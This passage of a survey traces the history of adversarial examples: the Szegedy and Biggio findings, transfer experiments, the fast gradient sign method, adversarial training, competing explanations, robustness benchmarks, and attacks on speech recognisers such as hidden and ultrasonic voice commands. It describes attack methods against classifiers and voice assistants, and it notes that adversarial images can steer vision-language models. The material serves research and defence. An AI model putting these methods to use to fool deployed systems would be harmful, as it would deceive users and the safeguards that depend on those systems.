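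The group measured distortion as √(Σ rᵢ²/n), where n is the number of values in the image. This is the L2 norm divided by √n, and it gives the typical change to a single value. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 of 255 grey levels. Biggio's 2025 slides illustrate the attack with an image of a school bus whose classification changes from "school bus" with 94% confidence to "ostrich" with 97%. The smallest perturbation that changed the label would have left the two classes nearly tied, so this one was larger than the minimum.

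The attack also worked on a network that had learned its features from ten million unlabelled YouTube images. The researchers had trained a simple car detector on those features, and slight changes to pictures of cars made the detector miss the cars.

Most of the measurements come from MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. For one network with two hidden layers, a distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. When the group instead added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, the digits became hard to read, but accuracy was still 51%.

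The difference comes from the direction of the perturbation. A distortion of 0.06 over 784 pixels has an L2 norm of about 1.7, while the noise has a norm of about 28 before any clipping to the permitted range. But the noise spreads over all 784 dimensions, so typically only 1/28 of its length lies along any one direction. It therefore moves the image about 1 in the attack's direction, less than the attack's 1.7.

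The same arithmetic makes the AlexNet figure less surprising. AlexNet takes images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values, so a distortion of 0.0065 corresponds to an L2 norm of about 2.5. This perturbation is larger than the one for the digits, but it is invisible because it is spread over nearly 200 times as many values.

Three of the six MNIST models were linear, with no hidden layers. Fooling the most accurate of them took a distortion of 0.062, compared with 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Depth therefore did not cause the digit classifiers' fragility. This fits the linear explanation Goodfellow and others proposed a year later. The other two linear models used stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Fooling them took distortions of 0.1 and 0.14, but their error rates on unaltered test images were 9.4% and 20%, compared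 with 7.4% for the most accurate linear model.

### Examples that fool other networks

To test whether adversarial examples exploit accidents of one network's training, Szegedy and colleagues made examples for each model and tried them on the others. The table gives the error rates for four of the six models. The last column is for a model whose hidden layer came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input.

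| Images altered for | Distortion | Linear, weak decay | Two layers of 100 | Two layers of 200 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 0.062 | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, medium decay | 0.1 | 87.1% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear, strong decay | 0.14 | 71.9% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| Two layers of 100 | 0.058 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| Two layers of 200 | 0.065 | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
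| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

The examples clearly transfer. Those made for the linear model with medium decay are no larger than the random noise, yet they caused 35.9% errors on the smaller two-layer network, where the noise caused none. But the paper's phrase "a relatively large fraction" overstates the transfer between some pairs of models. Between the two networks with hidden layers of 100 and 200 units, the rates were 6.6% and 20.3%, and the autoencoder model misclassified only 2 to 3% of the examples made for either. The examples that transferred best came from the models that were hardest to fool, but they were also the most heavily distorted, so the table can't separate the effect of the source model from that of the distortion.

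All these models had trained on the same images, so the group then split the 60,000 training images into halves. Networks A and B trained on the first half and network C on the second. A and C each had two hidden layers of 100 units, and B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. The researchers altered test images for each network, with an average distortion of about 0.06, and then amplified the same perturbations to 0.1. Each cell gives the error before and after amplification.

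| Images altered for | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100%, then 100% | 26.2%, then 98% | 5.9%, then 43% |
| B | 6.25%, then 96% | 100%, then 100% | 5.1%, then 22% |
| C | 8.2%, then 27% | 8.2%, then 50% | 100%, then 100% |
| None (random noise) | 2.2%, then 2.6% | 2.6%, then 2.8% | 2.4%, then 2.7% |

Before amplification, the images altered for A had little effect on C. Its error was 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size and 2.1% for unaltered images. After amplification, its error was 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. Szegedy's results therefore support going well past the decision boundary, which Biggio's group had argued for on other grounds.

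Goodfellow illustrates why training models on separate data offers so little protection. Two linear classifiers that learn to tell 3s from 7s on different subsets of MNIST end up with similar weights, and so with similar adversarial examples. In 2013 it was still unknown whether this carried over to large networks, because the transfer tests covered only small models trained on digits, none of them convolutional like AlexNet.

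Examples that many networks get wrong might be useful for training. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on a mixture of ordinary digits and adversarial examples, which they kept replacing as it learned. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Training this way helped only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. This was an early form of adversarial training, but the error rates are for unaltered digits, so they don't show that the network became harder to attack. Shalizi suspected that the procedure might just move the adversarial examples elsewhere.

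### How far the layers can stretch a perturbation

To explain how an invisible change could have such a large effect, Szegedy and colleagues calculated how much each layer of AlexNet can enlarge a perturbation. A Lipschitz constant of layer k is a number Lₖ such that, for every input x and perturbation r,

‖φₖ(x + r) − φₖ(x)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖.

If Lₖ = 3, the layer can make a perturbation at most three times as long. Most AlexNet layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights, add a constant and set negative values to zero. The constant cancels out of the difference between the outputs for the original and perturbed inputs, and setting negative values to zero never enlarges that difference. Lₖ is therefore at most the largest singular value of the matrix, which is the greatest factor by which it stretches any vector. The bound for the whole network is the product of the bounds for its layers.

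The bound was 2.75 for the first layer, between 7 and 11 for the other four convolutional layers, and between 3 and 4 for the last three layers. The product of these eight bounds is about 790,000, excluding the layers that normalise contrast.

Multiplying the layers' bounds gives a worst case that may never occur. Suppose one layer stretches the first of two coordinates by 10 and leaves the second alone, while the next layer does the reverse. The product of the bounds is 100, but no perturbation grows more than tenfold, because the two layers stretch different coordinates.

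If the Lipschitz bound were 2 and the true class led every other by 10 points, no perturbation with an L2 norm below about 3.5 could change the answer. With a bound of 790,000, the same lead rules out a change only for norms below about 0.00001. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, and that the analysis cannot explain transfer. They suggested penalising the bounds during training. Shalizi found the explanation unpersuasive because a Lipschitz constant describes the whole input space, whereas the puzzle is what happens near particular images.

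Later evidence suggests that the problem arises inside the network, before the final classification. Biggio and Roli describe an attack on the vision system of the humanoid robot iCub. As a simple defence, the system rejected images whose deep features were far from those of any training image. This worked only against small perturbations. Larger ones could give a picture of laundry detergent the deep features of a cup while it still looked like detergent. Retraining only the last layer can't fix this, because the detergent and the cup are indistinguishable by the time they reach it.

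### Dense pockets

The findings seemed to contradict the networks' accuracy, since a network that makes errors right next to almost every test image might be expected to make many on the test images themselves. Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of extremely low probability, so they almost never appear in a test set, but that these pockets are dense, like the rational numbers. Every point on a line has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, yet a point chosen at random is almost certain not to be rational.

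Martin Azizyan, a member of the Carnegie Mellon group, noted that a classifier could get a dense set of inputs wrong without affecting its average error. Shalizi agreed, but wished good luck to anyone trying to prove that "a countable dense subset of adversarial dogs" exists.

The comparison with rational numbers is not literally true. A network's scores change continuously with the input, so if the true class has the highest score for one image, it also has the highest score for every image within some small distance. If errors were dense, every such region would contain one. The experiments support the weaker claim that a search finds an error a short distance from each image tested.

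The amplified perturbations also suggest that adversarial examples lie in large regions that the network misclassifies, rather than in small pockets. When the perturbations were two-thirds larger, the error on the original network stayed at 100% and the error on the other networks rose. Going that much further in the same direction should often have led out of a small pocket.

The Carnegie Mellon slides record two other ideas. David Choi suggested that closeness to a boundary may be normal in very high-dimensional spaces, where most of the volume of any region lies near its surface. Shalizi suspected that the networks were doing exactly what their designers had asked. Even ten million training images leave wide gaps between them, and training for accuracy does not constrain what the network does in those gaps. Szegedy et al. left the matter open, writing that they did not know how often adversarial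 examples occur.

### Two papers, one discovery

Biggio and colleagues presented their attack at the ECML PKDD conference in Prague in September 2013. Szegedy's paper appeared online that December, and the group presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in Banff in April 2014. Goodfellow accepts that Biggio's paper came out first but calls the two "concurrent work". His earliest written record of Szegedy's findings is a 2012 email from the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. Szegedy's work was therefore under way well before the Prague conference, but Biggio's must also have begun before then, so the email does not establish which group had the idea first.

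Nobody disputes that the groups worked independently. Biggio and Roli write of a "parallel discovery" from different premises. Biggio is less even-handed in his 2025 slides, where he writes on one page that Szegedy's group "independently re-discovered" adversarial examples and on the next calls it an independent discovery. His larger complaint, shared with Roli, is that many papers date the whole field to 2014 and overlook a decade of research on spam and malware.

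On his website, Biggio says that his team was the first to formalise attacks on machine learning as optimisation problems and to demonstrate gradient-based evasion. The first claim is too broad, because Dalvi and colleagues, and then Lowd and Meek, had already looked for the smallest changes that would get spam past a filter. The second is better supported, at least by date of publication. In the 2013 evasion paper, Biggio's team credits its approach to a technique that Polina Golland published in 2002 for showing what a classifier has learned. Biggio's and Szegedy's groups therefore both drew partly on attempts to interpret classifiers.

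A smaller dispute concerns who first observed transfer. Goodfellow credits Szegedy's group, while Biggio and Roli claim the first such experiment for their own surrogate attack. Their PDF surrogates shared no training files with the target and worked about as well when trained on the true labels, so the September paper had already shown transfer between training sets. Szegedy's group added evidence of transfer between different architectures.

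The papers differ most in purpose. Biggio's group wanted to know how much damage an attacker could do, so they looked for the most confident error within a set limit on changes to the input. Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change that caused an error, which measures how sensitive the network is. Biggio and Roli say this choice led to the belief that adversarial examples must be minimally changed. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the Szegedy paper, had dropped that requirement by 2018. He now counts any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles an ordinary image and whether or not it succeeds.

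Szegedy's paper drew far more attention, probably because it fooled the best image classifiers of the day with pictures that looked the same to anyone. In 2024, ICLR made it runner-up for its first Test of Time award, behind Kingma and Welling's paper on variational autoencoders, and said that it had helped to start research on both attacks and defences. Biggio won ICML's Test of Time award in 2022 for his 2012 paper with Nelson and Laskov on poisoning the training data of support vector machines (AIhub, *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced*, 2022). ECML PKDD gave its Test of Time award for 2013 to a paper on estimating the area under precision-recall curves, rather than to Biggio's paper from that year.

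## The fast gradient sign method and the dispute over why adversarial examples exist

Szegedy's group had a slow method for making adversarial examples, and its pockets conjecture did not explain why the examples transfer. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation, that neural networks behave too much like linear models. That explanation also led to a much faster attack.

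### Many small changes that add up

Digital images usually store each pixel with 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should therefore ignore a perturbation if no pixel changes by more than that. A linear classifier may still respond to it because it adds up the effects of all the changes.

Its score is w · x, the weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose an attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε. The score then rises by

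ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The L∞ norm of the perturbation is ε however many inputs there are, but its effect grows with n.

For example, suppose every weight is +1 or −1, ε is 0.01, and the inputs vary independently from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.25.

| | 10 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score when each input moves by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign | 0.1 | 1,000 |
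| Typical change when each input moves by 0.01 in a random direction | 0.03 | 3 |
| Typical variation in score between ordinary images | 0.8 | 79 |

With 10 inputs, the attack moves the score by about an eighth of its ordinary variation, so it changes few answers. With 100,000 inputs, fewer than AlexNet takes, it moves the score by nearly 13 times its ordinary variation, whereas random changes to the inputs mostly cancel out.

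The argument depends on ordinary scores growing more slowly than n. If nearly every pixel in a picture of an ostrich added a fixed amount to the "ostrich" score, that score would also grow in proportion to n, and larger pictures would be no easier to attack.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

For a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, the fast gradient sign method is the most damaging attack possible within the L∞ limit. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

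Neural networks are not linear overall, but researchers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated a network as linear in the neighbourhood of each image, with the gradient in place of the weights. The result is the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The attacker wants to raise L, the training loss for the true label y. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0. If the gradient for a three-pixel picture is (0.5, −2, 0) and ε is 0.01, then δ is (0.01, −0.01, 0) and the loss rises by about 0.025. The attack computes one gradient, whereas L-BFGS needs many for each value of c.

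The paper's best-known example is a photograph of a panda, which the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one step with ε = 0.007, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On GoogLeNet's scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store.

The table shows the results for larger sets of images. The softmax classifier is a linear model with one score per class, and each unit of a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums. CIFAR-10 is a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes.

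| Model | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the changes to the digits are visible. The perturbation's L2 norm can be as high as 7, about four times that of the L-BFGS perturbations for digits. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the limit by arguing that each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits easily.

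They also shifted an image of one digit by increasing amounts ε along the attack direction. The network's scores changed almost linearly with ε, and it misclassified the image over a wide range of values. This contradicts the pockets conjecture and fits Szegedy's finding that amplified perturbations still work.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" suggested that adversarial examples transfer between models because networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. The paper tested this with examples made for a maxout network, counting how often other models that also got an example wrong chose the same wrong digit. A softmax classifier did so 84.6% of the time, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is much less linear, did so 54.3% of the time. Random choices among nine wrong digits would agree only about 11% of the time, so linearity probably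 isn't all that the models share.

The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of adversarial examples, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as evidence that nonlinear models can resist attack. But RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions they tried were hard to train. Averaging the outputs of several networks helped little. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of the examples made to fool it.

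### Adversarial training

The fast method made it practical to train on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues computed new ones at every training step and minimised the average of the losses on the original and altered images. This lowered a maxout network's error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. For a larger network, the error on fast-gradient examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left that error between 86% and 91%.

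Adversarial training is a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ].

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the worst permitted perturbation for each training image. The outer minimisation adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the worst perturbation can be computed exactly, and it lowers the true class's margin by ε‖w‖₁. Training against it therefore favours small weights, but this effect fades once the margin is large, unlike the effect of an ordinary weight penalty.

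For a neural network, a single gradient step only roughly approximates the worst-case perturbation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) extended adversarial training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* and found that it protected networks against one-step attacks. Some of these networks classified adversarial examples more accurately than the original images, because the attack uses the true label to compute the perturbation and the networks had learned to infer the label from the perturbation.

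A network can also learn to resist the one-step attack without becoming robust. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for one-step training on CIFAR-10, tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. With ε = 4/255, the network classified 61.58% of the attacked images correctly. With ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 84.89% on unaltered images but 0% under attack. The 17.9% error rate from 2014 was measured only against one-step attacks, so it may also overstate that network's robustness.

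The remedy was to take several smaller steps. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues introduced a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method:

δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and clipping keeps every entry of δ between −ε and ε. This is the 2013 projected gradient descent with the sign of the gradient in place of the gradient scaled to length 1. In 2017, Mądry's group added a random starting point and used the attack for training. According to Biggio, this was the first adversarial training that worked against many different attacks.

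Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe typical settings for CIFAR-10 of ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255. If the change to a pixel starts at zero, it could reach the limit in four steps, and the other six let it change direction as the gradient changes. Each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as a round of ordinary training.

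### Where the linear explanation falls short

A network that withstands one large step can still fail against several small ones. Such a network can't be close to linear over that distance, because if it were, the single step would have found the worst perturbation. Linearity makes attacks easy to compute, but a network can be vulnerable without it. Speech recognisers are another example, since Carlini and Wagner found that a single step could not produce a chosen transcript.

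The linear explanation also doesn't predict which directions a network will be sensitive to, or show why training makes it sensitive to them. Later explanations address these questions.

### Features that people do not use

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial perturbations exploit real patterns in the data, which they called non-robust features. These features help predict the correct label but are too faint or too strange for people to use, and a small perturbation can reverse them. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them.

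In their main experiment, the researchers train a new network on images that look mislabelled. They choose a random target class for each training image, alter the image until an existing network assigns it to that class, and give it that label. A picture that looks like a dog to people may therefore be labelled "ship". They train the new network on these images alone, then test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. If the perturbations were meaningless, the new network would do no better than chance.

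In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. The new network's accuracy was 62.0%, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, each class was given the label of the next, so every altered cat was labeled "deer". The visible content was then consistently paired with the wrong label, but accuracy was still 33.4%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the experiment to five sets of medical images.

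Preetum Nakkiran gave the main reply, also in 2019, by making adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. When Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on examples of this kind, accuracy was only 11.3% in the random version and 7.8% in the harder one. The perturbations apparently contain no useful features, and Crawford's group calls such examples "bugs".

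To estimate how common bugs are, the group compared the attacked network with four others that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a perturbation as a bug if it barely affected the other networks. By their loosest criterion, 64.3% of successful attacks were bugs when perturbations were limited to 1/255, but only 0.2% were at 8/255. This measure assumes that any perturbation that transfers to other networks reflects a feature of the data. The retraining results support that assumption, though the group says there is probably no sharp boundary between bugs and features.

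Non-robust features may also be less general than the 2019 paper suggested. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), Li and colleagues argued in 2023 that these features are useful only to networks trained on labelled data.

### Regions that fill the space of images

Another explanation is based on the number of dimensions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the region of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They started from random noise and adjusted it along the gradient until the network classified it as, say, a cat with that level of confidence. They repeated this many times and estimated the number of directions in which the resulting images varied.

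CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values. Almost all the images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to a class looked like noise to people. They varied in about 3,060 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the class. If the region that a network classifies as "cat" extends in nearly every direction, most images of other things are probably close to it, and a small perturbation is enough to reach it. Goodfellow's group had seen something similar in 2014, when a maxout network confidently classified 98.35% of random noise images as digits.

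Salvatore and colleagues predicted that more robust networks would have regions with fewer dimensions, and found this pattern across 18 networks. The regions in the most robust networks had about 250 dimensions. For a few classes, the images they classified confidently were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

This is a correlation, and adversarial training could be causing both the robustness and the lower dimension. The measurements also overlap with what they are meant to explain. The search starts from noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions, so if a small change is enough to make a network classify an image as a cat, the final images will vary in nearly as many directions. A high dimension may therefore largely restate the fact that the region is close to everything.

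### Features that share neurons

The fourth explanation concerns how networks represent features. A network may represent each feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. If it has more features than dimensions, the directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. Natural images usually activate only a few features at a time, so this interference stays small.

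An attacker can combine many small overlaps between features into a large effect. If 100 features each overlap with the "ostrich" feature by 0.1, activating each of them by 0.1 raises the "ostrich" reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as fully activating the "ostrich" feature itself. This is the linear argument applied to features inside the network instead of pixels.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this in small artificial networks where the correct answer could be calculated after any perturbation. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded and closely followed the directions the theory predicted. Transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the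 training data made the networks arrange their features the same way.

In image classifiers, the effect depended on how many dimensions the network had for representing the classes. When it had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlap between classes had a correlation of 0.89 with an attack's side effects on other classes. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

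Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In their small networks, more superposition led to more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, to study ResNet18, a standard image classifier. A multi-step attack raised the average number of active features in the last layer from 126 to 351. One-step examples raised it only to 128, which fits their account less well.

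They could not change superposition directly in a full-sized network, so they could not test whether it causes vulnerability there. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests instead that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, and that superposition falls because fewer features remain.

These explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for part of the problem. The evidence for non-robust features is the most direct, because the retraining experiment works on ordinary image classifiers and its result would be hard to explain without such features. But the experiment doesn't account for adversarial examples that don't exploit non-robust features.

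### Image robustness in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 models with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model in each category. These models all come from Amini and colleagues (2024), and no model on the leaderboard was more recent. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

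| Images and limit | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The L2 limit is the easier of the two for CIFAR-10, since changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.7. Some of the gap in accuracy on unaltered images exists because the best ordinary models use different designs from the robust ones. When Bunzel compared models of the same or similar design, the robust models were less accurate on unaltered images by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ limit and 8.5 on ImageNet.

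Larger models and more training data improve accuracy, but slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10 in 2024, up from a previous best of 71.07%, and estimated that accuracy would level off at about 90% however much computing power researchers used. Reaching that level with current methods would take 25,000 advanced chips about 3,000 years.

Some of the remaining error may come from the images rather than the models. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model misclassified, and they often misclassified them too. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90%. The team judged that 727 of the attacked images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Even attacks limited to 8/255 can therefore change what people see, at least when they target a robust model, though three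 researchers are a very small sample.

Vision-language models, which process both images and text, are also vulnerable, though RobustBench's categories don't include them. In 2023, Bailey and colleagues showed that adversarial images can control what such models write. Salvatore and colleagues tested CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption. Photographs typically score about 0.3 for a simple caption, but the group could alter images of noise to score at least 0.6 while still looking like noise. This worked as well when the caption was a string of random letters as when it was "a photo of a bedroom".

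In October 2025, Biggio summed up more than 20 years of work as "still small progress" and blamed the difficulty of reliable testing. His group had retested four defences with corrected attacks, which cut their accuracies from 35–94% to 0–9%. AttackBench addresses the same problem by comparing attacks. Researchers claim that nearly every new attack beats all the others, so the benchmark ran about 1,000 configurations of published attacks and ranked them by how small their perturbations were and how much computation they needed.

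"Small progress" slightly understates the results on CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks score about 0% under attack and the best defended network gets three-quarters of the images right. But these are tiny images in ten classes, and the attack can change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Biggio sees better prospects where inputs have few dimensions and attackers have limited options, as with his group's detectors for Android malware and SQL injection.

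## The first attacks on sound, 2015 to 2017

By the end of 2014, researchers could fool an image classifier with a single gradient step. Speech was harder to attack because a speech recogniser does much more processing between input and output.

### From sound wave to sentence

*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes the stages of a speech recogniser. The recogniser first filters out frequencies outside the range of the human voice and drops stretches that are too quiet to be speech. It then cuts the recording into short frames of about 20 milliseconds. At 16,000 samples per second, each frame has 320 numbers.

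Most recognisers of the time condensed each frame into a few numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). To compute them, a recogniser uses a Fourier transform to find the frame's power at each frequency. It then adds up the power in bands spaced to match human hearing, takes the logarithm of each total, and condenses the results with a cosine transform. CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, computes 13 coefficients per frame and adds 26 numbers that describe how the coefficients change over time.

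The next stage converts these features into text. Sphinx estimates which speech sound (phoneme) each frame belongs to, then assembles the phonemes into words. DeepSpeech, a newer recogniser, uses a neural network that gives probabilities for 28 symbols at each frame: the 26 letters, a space and a blank. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries information from one frame to the next.

Finally, a decoder chooses the text. As Carlini and Wagner explain, it merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. If a dash stands for the blank, "aab––b" becomes "abb". Several sequences can produce the same text. With three frames, "ab" can come from aab, abb, ab–, a–b or –ab, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. The decoder looks for the text with the highest total, but there are too many candidates to check all of them.

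An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 classes. DeepSpeech processes 50 frames per second, with 28 possible symbols for each frame, so five seconds of speech allow 28²⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶², sequences. An attacker who wants a particular sentence must get every letter right and in order, and changing one sound can affect how the network interprets later ones. An attacker who alters the features computed from the audio must also find a sound that produces them.

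### Music classifiers

Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, avoided the problem of sentences by attacking networks that sort music into ten genres. They suspected that these networks' high accuracy did not come from understanding music. One system's accuracy fell from 81% on a random split of a standard collection to 49% after the researchers removed faulty and duplicate files and kept artists from appearing in both the training and test sets.

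The networks' input was a series of spectra, each covering 46 milliseconds and overlapping the next by half, so most moments of the music contribute to two spectra. If an attacker changes one spectrum freely, there may be no sound that matches both. Kereliuk and colleagues added a correction to projected gradient descent. After each step, they converted the altered spectra into sound, using the original recording's phases (the timing of its waves), and recomputed the spectra from that sound.

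They tested two networks on Latin music, with practically no limit on the size of the perturbation. The accuracy of a network that classified each frame separately fell from 63% to 3%. The average signal-to-noise ratio was 37.8 dB, so the perturbation's amplitude was about 1% of the music's. The accuracy of a convolutional network that processed 2.35 seconds at a time fell from 63% to 21%, but this took perturbations about a third as strong as the music.

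In other tests, the attack could make a network assign almost any of the ten genres to the same recording, and it made a network label a Mozart symphony "reggae". Kereliuk and colleagues could hear the changes, but found them very minor and noticed no difference in the pitches, rhythm or lyrics.

Adversarial training barely helped. Accuracy under attack rose from 3% to 6% for the first network and stayed at 21% for the second, while both became less accurate on unaltered music. The training used one-step examples and the attack took up to 100 steps, so the result fits the later finding that one-step training gives little protection against multi-step attacks.

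### Commands that sound like noise

Security researchers attacked speech recognition with synthesised sounds instead of altered recordings. A phone would recognise these sounds as a command, but people would hear them as noise. *Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) takes its name from a phrase that Google Now, a voice assistant, often mistook for "OK Google". The researchers imagined an attacker playing these noise-like commands in a lift to make passengers' phones send expensive text messages.

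The method computes the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) of a spoken command and then rebuilds a sound from them. The rebuilt sound keeps most of the information the recogniser uses but loses much of what people rely on. The attacker adjusts four settings, such as the frame length and the number of coefficients, until people can't understand the result but the recogniser still identifies the command.

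Two of the researchers each listened to about 500 candidates, and the team kept those that people found hardest to understand. All the selected commands worked on a Samsung phone 30 cm from the loudspeakers. More than 95% of listeners understood the ordinary "OK Google", but most misheard the mangled version, with guesses such as "cookie coo coo" and "Seek approval".

In 2016, Carlini and colleagues, including the *Cocaine Noodles* team, repeated this attack under harder conditions, with background noise and two phones about three metres from the loudspeakers. The table shows how often the phones and paid listeners understood each command.

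| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, mangled | People, normal | People, mangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

People understood the distorted version of "Call 911" better than the normal one, although the researchers themselves had judged the distorted version unintelligible. They suggest that the phrase may be too familiar to Americans to disguise. An attacker could avoid this misjudgment by testing candidate commands on more listeners first.

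Their second attack assumed full knowledge of Sphinx. They started from the phonemes of the target phrase and used gradient descent to build, frame by frame, a sound that Sphinx would match to those phonemes. A phoneme may last a dozen frames in ordinary speech, but they used as few as four, because shorter phonemes make a phrase much harder for people to follow than for Sphinx.

At first, the sound worked only as a file. To make it work over the air, the researchers penalised spikes that a loudspeaker cannot reproduce, then repeatedly played the sound, recorded it and corrected for the difference. Producing "okay google, take a picture" took 32 hours. In a quiet room, with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, Sphinx recognised it 82 times out of 100. Listeners captured the meaning of the attack commands in only one of 377 transcriptions, compared with 74% of transcriptions of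 normal speech. When the researchers placed such a sound between two spoken phrases, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it.

### Ultrasound and the microphone

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, made commands that people cannot hear at all. The attacker uses the voice signal m(t) to vary the strength of a tone above 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing. If the tone's frequency is f, the transmitted sound is

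s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft).

A perfect microphone would output only a multiple of s, and the device's filter would remove it as ultrasound. Real microphones are slightly nonlinear, so their output is closer to A·s + B·s², where A and B are constants. The square of a cosine averages 1/2, so s² contains the slowly varying part

(1 + m)²/2 = 1/2 + m + m²/2.

The middle term is the original voice. It passes through the filter and reaches the recogniser, along with some distortion from m².

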